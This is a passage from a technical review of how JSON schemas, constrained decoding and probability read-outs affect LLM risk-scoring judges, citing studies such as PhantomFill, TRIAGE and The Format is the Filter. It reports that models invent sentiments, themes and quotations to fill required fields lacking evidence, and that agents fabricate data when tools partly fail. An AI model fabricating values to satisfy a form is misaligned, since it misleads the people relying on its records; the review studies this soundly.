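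P(Y* | x, R) = P(s*₁ | x, R) × P(s*₂ | x, R, s*₁) × … × P(s*_T | x, R, s*_<T)

If the schema permits Y*, masking divides each of these factors by its own Z*_t, the total probability of the permitted tokens at that step, which gives:

P_C(Y* | x, R) = P(Y* | x, R) / (Z*₁ × Z*₂ × … × Z*_T) ≥ P(Y* | x, R)

The inequality holds because no Z*_t can exceed 1. For a two-token answer with a probability of 0.40 and totals of 0.9 and 0.8, masking raises the probability to 0.40 / 0.72, or about 0.56. If the mask removes nothing, every total is 1 and the probability stays the same. The conclusion also holds for a decoder that always picks the most probable token. If it would write the correct answer without the mask, it will also write it with the mask, because the mask can only remove tokens it would not have picked.

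The proof does not apply when the schema forbids the correct answer, as with "unclear" in the login example. It also requires the correct answer to be one exact string. If a model usually writes "0.8" and the schema calls for two decimal places, accuracy could fall when the evaluator accepts either form, because the mask blocks "0.8" even though it would be marked correct.

Holding the reasoning R fixed matters just as much, because in a record with a reasoning field the mask is active while the model reasons and may change that reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues accept that the constraint could then make the judgement more or less accurate, since it can remove good lines of reasoning as well as bad ones.

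The inequality also applies only to the correct answer. In the earlier "not_applicable" example, token-by-token masking left "low" at 25% but made "not_applicable" the most common result. If "low" was correct, accuracy did not fall, as the proof requires, but most outputs changed from visible format errors to a wrong level that looked valid.

### What the matched experiments found

Nguyen and colleagues tested the argument on ten open models with up to 27 billion parameters and used an eleventh to extract answers. With the prompt and expected format unchanged, enforcing the format matched or improved accuracy in nearly every comparison. Some of the gains were very large, but they reflect parsing more than reasoning. Gemma 2 9B rose from 0% to 86.7% on school mathematics in JSON. Before enforcement, only 0.2% of its outputs passed a strict parser that rejected code fences and any text outside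 the record. The same model scored 83.6% when it reasoned in free text and another model extracted the answer, so it could evidently do the mathematics without enforcement.

The strict parser explains much of the apparent conflict with Lee and colleagues. When a correct answer in a malformed record counts as wrong, enforcing the format can raise measured accuracy a great deal. Lee and colleagues counted such answers as right, which removes that gain and leaves a small average loss.

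A further test separated the effect of the JSON format from the effect of restricting the answer. Ten models solved the last-letter puzzle in free text and then wrote the answer in JSON. Enforcing only the JSON format changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points for nine of them. Requiring exactly four letters added between 1.0 and 17.4 points. That requirement gives a model information about the answer, because every correct answer has four letters. Limiting a judge to three risk levels gives it much less information, since the list does not help it choose among them.

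The same team also ran a small test that is closer to risk scoring, in which four models labelled film reviews as positive or negative. Restricting their output to those two words left accuracy unchanged for three models and raised it by 0.2 points for the fourth. In another condition, the prompt still asked for "Positive" or "Negative", but the decoder permitted only substitutes such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing", and accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points. Accuracy could fall in the same way if someone renamed the risk levels in a schema without updating the prompt.

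### Small models and wrong records that look right

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or a cheap graphics card. Each model answered 1,000 generated questions on arithmetic, strings, object tracking, logic and tool use. The relevant comparison is between JSON requested in the prompt and a schema enforced during decoding that allowed only the answer.

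| Share of all outputs | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid record, right answer | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid record, wrong answer | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| Invalid record | 38.5% | 0.0% |

Ray also reports that answer accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. The higher figure includes right answers that the prompted models gave in invalid records, which a receiving program would have rejected. Among usable records, the number of right answers barely changed, but the number of wrong answers rose by about four-fifths. A format check would have passed all of those wrong answers.

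Both Qwen models lost accuracy under the schema, and a larger Qwen model with 3 billion parameters still lost 15.3 points. SmolLM2 gained accuracy because it had been poor at producing JSON from a prompt, though its accuracy also depended on which program enforced the schema.

Ray's most striking result comes from a test with 200 calendar requests. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters produced only valid records with and without format enforcement, but enforcement reduced the share with the right details from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the errors were in the length of the meeting. In one case, a request for 30 minutes became a valid entry for 180.

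This result is hard to reconcile with the proof. If the model already writes valid records, a mask that permits those records should remove almost nothing. Ray offers no mechanism, but the two conditions may have differed in more than the mask. The published prompt template does not name the argument fields, yet every prompted record had names such as "duration_minutes" exactly right, so the model probably received the schema or an example some other way. If the enforced run lacked that information, this would be the same unequal comparison that Kurt found in 2024. Alternatively, the grammar may have required a field order or spacing that the model would not have chosen, while the validator accepted any. Until somebody repeats the test with identical prompts and publishes the token probabilities, the result is a warning about that particular setup and poor evidence against the proof.

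### Reasoning first and formatting second

In the three studies from 2026, models generally did better when they finished reasoning before they filled in the record. Lee and colleagues tested two ways to do this. In the two-turn method, the model answers in free text from a prompt that doesn't mention the format, and a second call turns the answer into a record. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations and worsened it in two, with an average gain of 6.8 points. In the other method, the model writes a hidden chain of reasoning ("thinking") before its visible answer. This improved accuracy in 43 combinations and worsened it in 11, with an average gain of 9.2 points.

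Both averages include some improvement beyond recovering the accuracy lost to the format. The two-turn results were about two points better than free text, so the second call seems to have done more than reformat. Thinking also helped some models in free text. Qwen3 32B, for example, rose from 84.4% to 93.7% on mathematics. Comparing structured answers with free text is more informative when thinking is on for both. The difference was then between −3 and +4 points in 17 of 18 model-task pairs, and +8 in the other. Thinking therefore removes nearly all of the format tax on these tasks, but it did not do so for writing quality, which may matter for the rationale.

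Nguyen and colleagues used a method with less overhead, in which the model reasons in free text and the decoder constrains only the final answer, all within one call. This added fewer than 15 tokens. On the last-letter puzzle, Llama 3 8B scored 71.0% this way but only 2.0% when it had to reason inside the JSON record. For Qwen3.5 27B, the scores were 95.7% and 93.3%. The weakest models seem to gain the most from reasoning outside the JSON record.

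In Ray's smaller study of four models, 26.8% of answers were valid and correct when the schema had room only for the answer, 36.5% when it also had room for a rationale, and 40.7% when the model solved the task first and formatted the answer afterwards.

One reason may be that a format request shortens the model's working. In Lee and colleagues' data, 71% of structured responses were shorter than the free-text response to the same question, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Answers that had been right in free text were most likely to become wrong when the length changed most, in either direction. This is only a correlation, and some answers would have changed on a repeat run because the models sampled their output at random. Still, a rationale of at most 30 words leaves very little room for reasoning, and it may be the only visible working if the judge has no thinking mode and no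 free-text step.

### How far this carries over to risk scores

Format constraints reduce accuracy most on tests that need several exact steps in a row, where one mistake makes the answer wrong. Judging a login alert mostly means weighing a few clues, so we can reasonably expect a smaller loss, and the oldest study offers some support for this.

Tam and colleagues also gave their models four classification tasks. JSON mode scored higher than free text in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and task for which they report both. The largest gain was in medical diagnosis, where the model reads a patient's profile and chooses one of 49 diseases, a task fairly similar to choosing a risk level. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 41.6% in free text, 60.3% when the prompt asked for JSON and 84.9% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that restricting the possible answers prevented errors in selecting one. But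 Kurt's objection to unequal prompts applies to these gains as much as to the losses on mathematics, so neither the 84.9% nor the earlier 0.7% is a reliable measure of the format's effect.

The results of Lee and colleagues are also a reason not to assume that choosing from a short list protects a judge's accuracy. When the prompt asked for JSON without enforcement, the six open-weight models lost an average of about 7 points on both the multiple-choice science questions and the mathematics questions. Only 7 of 48 comparisons were significant in science, against 41 of 48 in mathematics, but there were fewer than half as many science questions, so the test could easily miss a real effect.

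The best guess is that asking for a short JSON record has little effect on the risk level chosen by a recent commercial model that thinks before it answers. A small open model without thinking could plausibly lose several points of accuracy, and turning off enforcement would recover only a small part of that loss. These guesses apply only to the risk level, because none of these experiments measured how a format changes a stated probability. A judge could choose the same level in free text and in JSON but state a probability of 0.70 in one and 0.90 in the other.

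The two-turn method also needs more care with a probability than with a mathematics problem. A free-text solution to a mathematics problem normally ends with the number that the second call has to copy, but a free-text assessment of a login might end with "this is probably an account takeover". The second call would then have to invent a probability, such as 0.80. The first prompt should therefore ask for the probability, even if it leaves the rest of the formatting to the second call.

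## What happens when a required field has no evidence behind it

The proof about masking does not cover a required field with no evidence behind it, because the schema has no place for the correct answer, which is that the value cannot be determined. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested thirteen models in this situation. It is a preprint by a single independent researcher, but it is the most direct evidence on the question.

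### One question in three formats

Usman wrote inputs that leave out the very material the question is about. In the main test, forty social media posts come with counts of likes and replies (12,400 likes and 870 replies in one example) but without the text of any reply. The models had to describe how people were reacting, in three formats:

- Two to four sentences of prose.
- A JSON record in which every field has an escape value, meaning a permitted value that lets the model decline to answer. Closed lists include "insufficient_evidence", and text fields and arrays (lists of values) can be null.
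- A JSON record with no escape values. It requires a sentiment from a closed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quotation.

A program scored the JSON records and counted any concrete value in an unanswerable field as a fabrication. An LLM judge scored the prose and agreed with a second judge on 93% of responses, though Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.61.

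| Share of trials with a fabrication | Prose | JSON with escape values | JSON with required fields only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other open-weight models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

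Each figure comes from 40 trials, except Opus's two JSON figures, which come from 53. Ten of the thirteen models fabricated every time when the fields were required. GPT-5.5 changed the most. It fabricated in one of 40 trials in prose, in none with escape values, and in all 40 without them. In one record with required fields, it described opinion as "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never seen.

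Usman concludes that "the form itself causes hallucination", which is true of GPT-5.5 but of few other models. The nine open-weight models already fabricated in 91% of prose trials on average, so required fields could raise that average by at most nine points. For most of the small models, the question alone was enough to produce a fabrication in any format. Besides GPT-5.5, only Gemma 4 e4B fabricated over 20 points more often with required fields than in prose. Sonnet fabricated slightly less often in JSON than in prose.

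The comparison with prose is also uneven. The JSON record has fields for themes and a quotation, which a prose answer can leave out, so the format is not the only thing that changes, as Usman says it is. Comparing the two JSON formats is fairer because both contain these fields. GPT-5.5 still shows a difference in this comparison, and it is too large to be chance in 40 trials. The 95% confidence intervals are 0–9% with escape values and 91–100% without them. The difference between Opus's 9% and 13% could easily be chance.

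Without an escape value, any sentiment on the list counts as a fabrication, even "mixed". A model can avoid fabricating only by breaking the schema, so the last column, including its 100% figures, mostly measures whether a model fills in the form or refuses to.

### Escape values that models leave unused

Adding escape values eliminated fabrication for GPT-5.5 but made little difference to most of the open-weight models, which still fabricated in 94% of trials on average. Gemma 4 26B was an exception. It avoided fabrication in 40% of trials with escape values, compared with 12% in prose, so Usman overstates the result in writing that all nine open-weight models ignored the option. The paper calculates escape use as 1 minus the fabrication rate, so it also counts responses that broke the schema as using the escape.

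Usman then enforced the schemas with constrained decoding on five open-weight models. When the schema had no escape values, 98% to 100% of the records contained fabrications, which constrained decoding nearly guarantees. When the grammar allowed escape values, the models never used them for the sentiment, the themes or the quoted reaction in 200 trials (the paper's text gives 203, but its table adds up to 200). Two models used "insufficient_evidence" for a fourth field, the level of controversy, a total of 12 times.

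Usman takes this pattern as a sign that the models use the escape only where they lose nothing by it. But twelve outputs from two models are weak evidence for a motive. The models may have found controversy harder to guess, because a large number of likes is much better evidence of approval than of controversy.

The test also covered only five models, all of which had fabricated in at least 98% of trials when the prompt offered escape values without enforcement. Hardware limits excluded Gemma 4 26B, the open-weight model that had fabricated least often. The test shows that putting an escape value in the grammar does not make models like these use it, but other open-weight models might fabricate less.

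Other studies have found that models use null more often. In *From Handwriting to Structured Data* (2026), a benchmark of handwritten forms, most models recognised empty fields at least 85% of the time. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so 93% of the time and had the lowest hallucination rate, 7%. But an empty box is visible on a form, whereas a model reading a post has to notice that the replies are missing.

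Allowing null also reduced unsupported answers in a diffusion language model, which fills in a row of blanks over several passes instead of writing from left to right. *Unveiling the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Model in Controllable Generation* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used such a model to extract details such as birth dates and occupations from short biographies. With an ordinary prompt, about 40% of the fields contained information that the text did not support. A rigid JSON template raised this to about 46%, and a version that let the model fill unused slots with null lowered it to 33–34%. Null also served as padding for slots that were too long, so some of the improvement may have come from leaving the model less space to fill with invented text.

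Models also underuse the option to decline even when no JSON record is involved. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave models from 2024 difficult science questions. Correct answers and refusals both scored zero and wrong answers lost a point, so refusing was always the best choice. The models refused only 6% to 42% of the questions. When the same rule applied to a gamble with no question to solve, they refused 93% to 99% of the time. They could evidently work out that refusing was better, but mostly failed to do so when they also had a question to solve.

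An escape value can also cause the opposite problem, where the model chooses it for cases it could have answered. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) calls this "abstention inflation", in which the wording of the prompt, and not only real uncertainty, leads a model to choose "Unknown". A low fabrication rate is therefore good only if the model still answers cases with enough evidence.

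### Closed lists and free text

Usman's second test used 20 customer support tickets that gave details such as the priority and the number of earlier contacts, but had a note in place of the message saying that nobody had transcribed the call. GPT-5.5 again fabricated in 0% of trials when answering in prose, 0% with escape values and 100% with required fields.

Within the required records, the results for GPT-5.5 varied by field:

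| Required field | What it accepts | Fabrications in 20 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Customer sentiment | One value from a closed list | 20 |
| Main complaints | An array of text values | 3 |
| Representative quotation | Any text | 0 |

In the quotation field, GPT-5.5 wrote that no quotation was available, which satisfied the schema because a text field can hold a disclaimer. The closed list accepted only its own values, so the model had to choose one or break the schema. The array required a minimum number of entries, but each entry was text and could also hold a disclaimer. These results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that GPT-5.5 "quotes customers it never heard".

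Usman's scoring treats a sentiment of "frustrated" and an invented quotation as the same error. The quotation is a fabrication, but "frustrated" is closer to an unsupported judgement, and it may be a reasonable guess about someone who has contacted support three times about a high-priority problem. Risk scoring also depends on inferences from indirect signs. Some answers that PhantomFill counts as fabrications would, in risk scoring, be ordinary judgements made with too much certainty, so its rates don't transfer directly to risk scores.

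*Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) tests a stricter kind of missing evidence. Each task has a table of five candidates in which one value that could decide the answer is marked as not supplied. Every table has two hidden completions, one in which the missing value leaves a single qualifying candidate and one in which it does not. The model sees the same table in both cases, and the prompt says that a missing value means unknown, not false. If the model cannot obtain the value, the supported answer is a null candidate with the status "not_established". A guess is much harder to defend here than in the case of a post with thousands of likes.

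### Refusal by breaking the schema

Haiku had a fabrication rate of 0% with required fields because it never filled them in. In all 40 trials, it explained in prose why it could not complete the record honestly. Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials. On the support tickets, Haiku and Sonnet refused all 20 times when the fields were required. Opus instead returned JSON of its own design, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. When the tickets included a transcript, GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models filled in every required field correctly, so the refusals depended on the missing evidence.

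A refusal in prose is honest, but it stops the pipeline because the parser needs a record and reports an error. That error looks much the same as a technical failure. Opus's improvised record can be parsed and gives a reason, but it has the same problem unless a developer has written software to recognise it. In the main test, only GPT-5.5 with escape values produced neither fabrications nor format errors.

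Automatic retries can turn an honest refusal into a fabricated record. Suppose each attempt has a 13% chance (Opus's fabrication rate) of producing a fabricated record that passes validation, and every other output fails. If the pipeline allows four independent attempts, the chance of ending up with a fabricated record is 1 − 0.87⁴, or about 43%. Sending the validation error back to the model might raise that chance further, since it amounts to asking the model to supply the missing fields.

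Usman tested the Claude models and GPT-5.5 through their companies' command-line tools and used constrained decoding to enforce the schema only for the open-weight models. Constrained decoding would block both Haiku's prose and Opus's improvised record. We don't know what the two models would write instead, so a team that relies on a model to refuse should repeat its tests after turning on constrained decoding.

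Refusal also depended on the subject. Sonnet fabricated the mood of a crowd in 90% of trials but never fabricated anything about a customer. Usman suggests that safety training may lead the model to treat putting words in one person's mouth as more harmful than summarising a crowd, or that a request for an exact quotation may make the missing transcript more obvious. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Sonnet behaved so differently on two fairly similar tasks that neither result is a good guide to how it would score an account takeover.

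### Why models fill in the field

According to Usman, companies train models to treat a schema as a hard constraint and abstention as a soft preference, so models follow the schema when the two conflict. This is plausible but still a conjecture, because the study compared finished models without varying their training. The command-line tools may also have added hidden instructions. Usman argues that these could only have made the effect look smaller, but instructions written for a coding assistant might just as easily push the model to complete the task, which would make the effect look larger.

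A model may also have learned that people want the field filled. *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of structured output from images, includes a prompt with rules for when the model cannot extract a required value. If the schema specifies no default, the model should use the first value in a closed list, or a row of "#" characters in a text field. In the login schema, the first value is "low", so a model following this rule would report low risk when evidence is missing.

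Usman also tested an explicit instruction not to infer sentiment. In an earlier version of the prose task, it cut fabrication from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it made no difference to GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B or the two Gemma models. Phi-4, which had fabricated every time, stopped fabricating completely and returned records full of nulls, while Opus continued to avoid fabrication. Each model had only ten trials. The paper reports no test that combined the instruction with escape values, which is probably what most designers would try first.

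Two 2026 benchmarks, both called ExtractBench, count a value invented for a blank field as a hallucination, so Usman's claim that existing benchmarks of structured output score only answerable fields is not quite right. *ExtractBench* (February 2026) scores these errors separately from omissions, and *ExtractBench* (July 2026) also gives credit for a correct null. PhantomFill's useful addition is to ask the same question with and without the escape. No independent replication or rebuttal seems to have appeared yet, although Usman released the test generator, the scoring program and more than 4,500 model outputs, which should make replication easy.

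### Forced structure in images

Similarly, a model asked to locate an object in an image can return valid coordinates for the wrong place. *FindIt* (2026) asked nine models to draw bounding boxes, the rectangles that mark an object's position. Most box formats consist of four numbers. When a prompt asked for an unfamiliar format, such as the centre, width and height, models often returned four numbers in the format from their training. The parser accepted them, but they described a different rectangle.

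In FindIt's single-class detection task, GPT-5.4 followed the output format in 100% of responses but scored only 42.5% on F1, which penalises both missed objects and wrong boxes, even with the format that suited it best. However, most FindIt questions are about objects that are present, so we can learn little from it about missing evidence.

*Using Vision Language Foundation Models to Generate Plant Simulation Configurations* (Yun, Uyehara and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on turning aerial images of cowpea plots into JSON records with plant counts, positions and other measurements. The models could produce valid JSON, but their errors were often larger than those of baselines taken from the dataset, particularly when the image gave little information and the models relied on prior knowledge. A risk judge given an almost empty alert could fall back on general knowledge in the same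 way.

In *Tone Matters*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) generated 600 images in which the requested detail was missing or illegible, such as a clock without hands, and questioned three small open models about them in increasingly forceful language. Fabrication rose sharply between the mildest prompt, in which the model was asked whether the detail was clearly visible, and the next, in which it was asked to try to transcribe it. One model answered that the time was not visible, but gave it as about 3:13 when asked for a transcription. The yes-or-no question allowed the model to answer honestly that the detail was not visible, much as an escape value would.

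After that, more forceful prompts did not steadily increase fabrication. Hong and colleagues attribute part of the effect to rigid formatting, but the fourth-level prompts they print only say that the model is "required to provide the transcription". Those prompts impose no schema, so the study is evidence about the effect of demanding an answer, not the effect of requiring JSON.

### A login alert without its history

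Suppose the service storing the account's login history is down when the login alert arrives. The alert still reports the time, the country and four failed password attempts, but the judge cannot determine whether the country or the device is new to the account.

If PhantomFill's results carry over, the rationale is the field most likely to indicate that evidence is missing, since "Login history unavailable" easily fits within 30 words but can't be entered as a risk level.

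PhantomFill did not test a probability field, so any claim about how models fill one without evidence is an inference. Like a closed list, a number leaves no room for a disclaimer. A probability can express uncertainty about the event, which a sentiment label cannot, but it doesn't show how much evidence the estimate is based on.

Imagine that the missing history would show regular logins from the same country in 40% of alerts like this one, and that the chance of takeover in those cases is 5%. In the other 60%, the history would show no such logins, and the chance is 80%. Without the history, the correct probability is:

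0.40 × 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.50

Another alert might have a complete history but conflicting evidence, and also a 50% chance of being a takeover. The two records would contain the same number but call for different responses. The incomplete alert needs its history restored, which would move its score to 0.05 or 0.80, while the complete alert needs a proper investigation.

A judge with no evidence might also write 0.50 because it is the middle of the scale. This is usually a poor estimate. If 2% of all alerts are takeovers, an alert with no useful information should get a probability of 0.02. A score of 0.50 would rank it above an alert whose evidence supports a 30% chance. Over many such alerts, answering 0.50 gives a Brier score of 0.25, compared with about 0.02 for answering 0.02. The judge can only give the better answer if it has the 2% figure.

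Allowing null in the probability field would separate missing evidence from balanced evidence, if the model used it. Another option is a separate field for whether to answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) uses one with the values "answer" and "abstain", next to a confidence from 0 to 100. Asking the small models in that study to abstain failed when the context was misleading. In the login example, a history that belonged to another employee could cause the same failure, because the judge would be given plenty of evidence and have no obvious reason to abstain.

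How the alert reports missing data may matter as much as the schema. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that LLM agents fabricated information in 35.2% of cases when a software tool returned partial data, but in 16.0% when it returned an explicit denial with the same structure. The rate fell from 25% to 0% for a DeepSeek reasoning model, but only from 37% to 33% for Llama 3.1 8B. If the history lookup fails, the alert should therefore say so, because an empty list of previous countries could look like an account that had never logged in from anywhere.

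The same study added a monitor that checked the agents' work and could return it for correction. It cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% when a tool had partly succeeded. The monitor worked best where it could compare a stated value with the tools' outputs or recalculate it from the retrieved data. It could catch a country that isn't in the alert, but it probably couldn't tell when a probability was unsupported.

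## How a probability is read from a language model

How far to trust a probability depends partly on how the developer obtained it. The developer can get one for the login alert in three common ways. The first is to have the judge write a number, called a verbalised probability, like the 0.80 in the record. The second is to ask a yes-or-no question and look up the probability the model assigned to "yes" as its next token. The third is to ask the same question many times and calculate the share of "yes" answers. The three methods often give different numbers, and they require different access to the model.

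### A number the model writes

A verbalised probability works with any model and any prompt. Most scoring records use one because it takes only a few extra tokens.

When a model writes "0.85", the decoder picks "0", ".", "8" and "5" in turn (some models have a single token for "85"), just as it picks the words of the rationale. This process does not require the number to match any probability inside the model. The model might give the digit "8" a token probability of 0.40, but that is the chance of writing an 8, not a direct measure of the account's risk. The model may have learned in training to write higher numbers for riskier cases, but only a comparison with outcomes can show whether it did.

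The two decimals also suggest that the judge can tell an 85% risk from an 84% risk, which takes a lot of data to verify. An analyst would need about 4,900 alerts scored 0.85 to measure their takeover rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence.

### The token probability of "yes"

For a token probability, the developer might ask, "Did someone other than the owner make this login? Answer yes or no." *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the usual formula:

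p(yes) = Σ q(v) over V_yes / [Σ q(v) over V_yes + Σ q(v) over V_no]

Here q(v) is the model's probability for token v at the position of the answer. V_yes is the set of tokens that count as yes, such as "Yes" and "yes", and V_no is the set that counts as no. If the "yes" tokens have a total probability of 0.60, the "no" tokens 0.20 and all other tokens 0.20, then p(yes) is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. A written "yes" carries much less information, because a decoder that always picks the most probable token would write "yes" whether that token's probability was 0.51 or 0.99.

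This method needs only one call and one token of output, but the developer needs access to the model's token probabilities. Open-weight models provide all of them, while hosted services provide some or none. According to *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), OpenAI and DeepSeek return the 20 most probable tokens at each position. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), a study of judges that assess images, found the same limit for Gemini 2.5 Flash and gave any rating outside the top 20 a probability of 0.00001. In a risk queue, giving every missing token the same probability would hide differences among the safest alerts, where "yes" may fall outside the top 20.

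The program also has to find the token that contains the rating. A judge that reasons first may write "Step 2" or "5 charts" before its rating, so the program in the image study searched for the label "Score:" and took the next digit. It found the correct digit in all 300 outputs that the researchers checked by hand.

Even with this access, a developer usually cannot recover the model's full distribution over values such as 0.80 and 0.85. When a value spans several tokens, the service returns probabilities only along the token sequence the model generated.

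A larger difficulty is that the token probability of "yes" measures how likely the model is to say yes, which can rise with the risk without being equal to it. If a model's best estimate of the risk is 30%, the sensible answer to the yes-or-no question is "no", and the model might give that answer with a probability of 0.99. The token probability of "yes" would then be 0.01.

### The share of "yes" over repeated samples

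Counting answers needs no special access, but each extra sample requires another call. The result is also coarse, because ten samples can give only eleven different shares. If the model's long-run share is 0.80, the standard error with ten samples is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 10), or about 0.13. With 30 samples it is about 0.07.

If the model answers immediately and the temperature is 1, the share of "yes" answers approaches the token probability as the number of samples grows. Temperature controls how random the decoder's choices are, so changing it changes the risk scores. At 0.7, a token probability of 0.80 would produce "yes" about 88% of the time, and at zero every run would normally give the same answer.

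If the model reasons before answering, repeated sampling also captures how its reasoning varies between responses. *TRIAGE* (Jang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), a study of risk prediction in intensive care, shows two responses from the same model about the same patient. One mentions only signs of deterioration and predicts death, while the other mentions only signs of recovery and predicts survival.

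The extra calls may not be worthwhile. When Jang and colleagues tested predictions of hospital deaths, the share of "yes" answers ranked patients better than one written probability only once they had about 30 samples per patient. Because written probabilities were much cheaper, they used them for their later comparisons with untrained models.

### Expected scores over rating tokens

Token probabilities can also make a short rating scale more informative. The expected score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities:

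E = Σ s × q(s) / Σ q(s)

Here s is a rating and q(s) is the probability of its token. Suppose low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, and the judge assigns these probabilities to two alerts:

| | Low (1) | Medium (2) | High (3) | Other tokens | Level written | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | High | 2.375 |
| Alert B | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | High | 2.875 |

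For alert A, the calculation is (1 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.30 + 3 × 0.40) / 0.80 = 2.375. Both records would show "high", but B has the higher expected score. Without the division by 0.80, A would score 1.9, below medium, because some of the probability is on tokens that are not ratings.

In *TRUSTJUDGE*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) prove that a single written rating can hide differences that an expected score preserves. They also had judges rate answers on a finer scale and took the expected score. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, this reduced how often the ratings contradicted a direct comparison of two answers, from 23.3% of cases to 14.9%.

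The formula is worth checking before copying this method, because the printed equation doesn't match the text. The text describes converting probabilities to logits (the raw scores from which a model calculates its probabilities) and then normalising them, but the equation applies the exponential function to the probabilities themselves. Used as printed, it would change the scores above from 2.375 and 2.875 to about 2.10 and 2.25, pulling both towards the middle.

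An expected score is not a probability of takeover. Its calculation treats the steps from low to medium and from medium to high as equal. The score is 2.0 both for an alert rated medium with certainty and for one with its probability split evenly between low and high.

### Few values and many ties

Jang and colleagues measured how coarse written probabilities are. Two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, estimated the risk of death for 3,228 patients in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. The models gave each estimate without reasoning first.

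| Model and reading | Most common value | Three most common | Seven most common | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, written | 37.0% | 55.0% | 75.3% | 55 |
| gpt-oss-120b, token | 2.3% | 6.0% | 10.5% | 1,375 |
| Qwen3-14B, written | 32.9% | 59.3% | 86.5% | 37 |
| Qwen3-14B, token | 2.3% | 6.5% | 14.0% | 137 |

The percentages are shares of all patients. In the first row, for example, 37.0% of patients, nearly 1,200 people, received the most common score, so a triage queue could not put them in order. The last column counts every value that appeared at least once, so it overstates how varied the written scores were. gpt-oss-120b used 55 values, but seven of them covered three-quarters of the patients.

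The table measures only how finely the scores divide the patients. A random number generator would produce even more distinct values but be useless for triage. Qwen3-14B's 137 token values are surprisingly few for a continuous quantity, perhaps because of rounding in the model's calculations.

In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) at the investment company Vanguard investigated how much of this coarseness comes from the scoring format. They had three judges use each of five formats to score 15,406 chatbot responses: accept or reject, a rating from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a comparison with a fixed response, and a tournament between responses.

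The format explained 97% of the variance in how often two responses tied and 99% of the variance in how many distinct values appeared. The choice of judge explained less than 0.5% of either. Gondara and colleagues acknowledge that much of this is arithmetic, since a scale with two values must produce ties at least half the time.

A more informative question is how much of a scale the judges use. Gondara and colleagues measure this with the effective number of levels:

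D₂ = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the share of responses that received score i. The sum is the chance that two randomly chosen responses have the same score, so D₂ is the number of equally used scores that would give the same chance of a tie. If a judge gives half its cases one score and a quarter each to two others, the chance of a tie is 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.375. D₂ is then about 2.7, although the judge used three scores. Dividing D₂ by the number of permitted scores gives the effective share of the scale that the judge uses.

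| Format | Permitted values | Chance of a tie | Effective levels | Capacity used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 2 | 50–58% | 1.7–2.0 | 87–100% |
| 1 to 5 | 5 | 24–30% | 3.3–4.2 | 66–83% |
| 0 to 100 | 101 | 10–14% | 7.0–9.9 | 7–10% |

On the 100-point scale, each judge used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values, and between 75% and nearly 100% of its scores were multiples of five. The DeepSeek judge gave 70% of responses a score of 85, 75, 65 or 45. A two-decimal field from 0.00 to 1.00 also has 101 possible values, so a risk judge may well leave most of them unused.

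Still, all three judges agreed with GPT-4's choice of the best response more often on the 100-point scale than on either shorter one. But avoiding round numbers doesn't indicate a better judge. Nemotron used multiples of five least often and also agreed least with GPT-4.

These judges assessed the quality of chatbot responses, not risk. A low D₂ is not always a fault. If 98% of login alerts are harmless, even an excellent judge would give most of them similar low scores. The judges always wrote their most probable answer, without reasoning. Gondara and colleagues point out that expected scores or repeated sampling would make even the short scales nearly continuous.

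### Which reading ranks cases better

*Probabilistic Medical Predictions of Large Language Models* (Gu, Desai and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of written and token probabilities. Six open-weight models answered two-option questions from five medical datasets. With one exception, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than written probabilities did. The advantage was larger for smaller models and for datasets in which one option was rarely correct.

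The written probabilities were mostly multiples of 10%, and some contradicted the model's own answer by giving the option it had chosen less than a 50% chance. Most models also assigned very high token probabilities to their answers, even when the answers were wrong. Four of the five datasets consisted of exam-style questions, so the study mainly measured confidence in an answer. Its results do not show which method would better predict whether a patient will die or an account has been stolen.

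Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, found a similar difference on a much larger set of judgements. They had GPT-4o mini rate 96,800 journal articles from their titles and abstracts, using the UK's 1* to 4* scale for assessing university research. One prompt asked for the percentage chance of each rating. Another asked for a single rating, and Thelwall and Yang calculated an expected score from the token probabilities.

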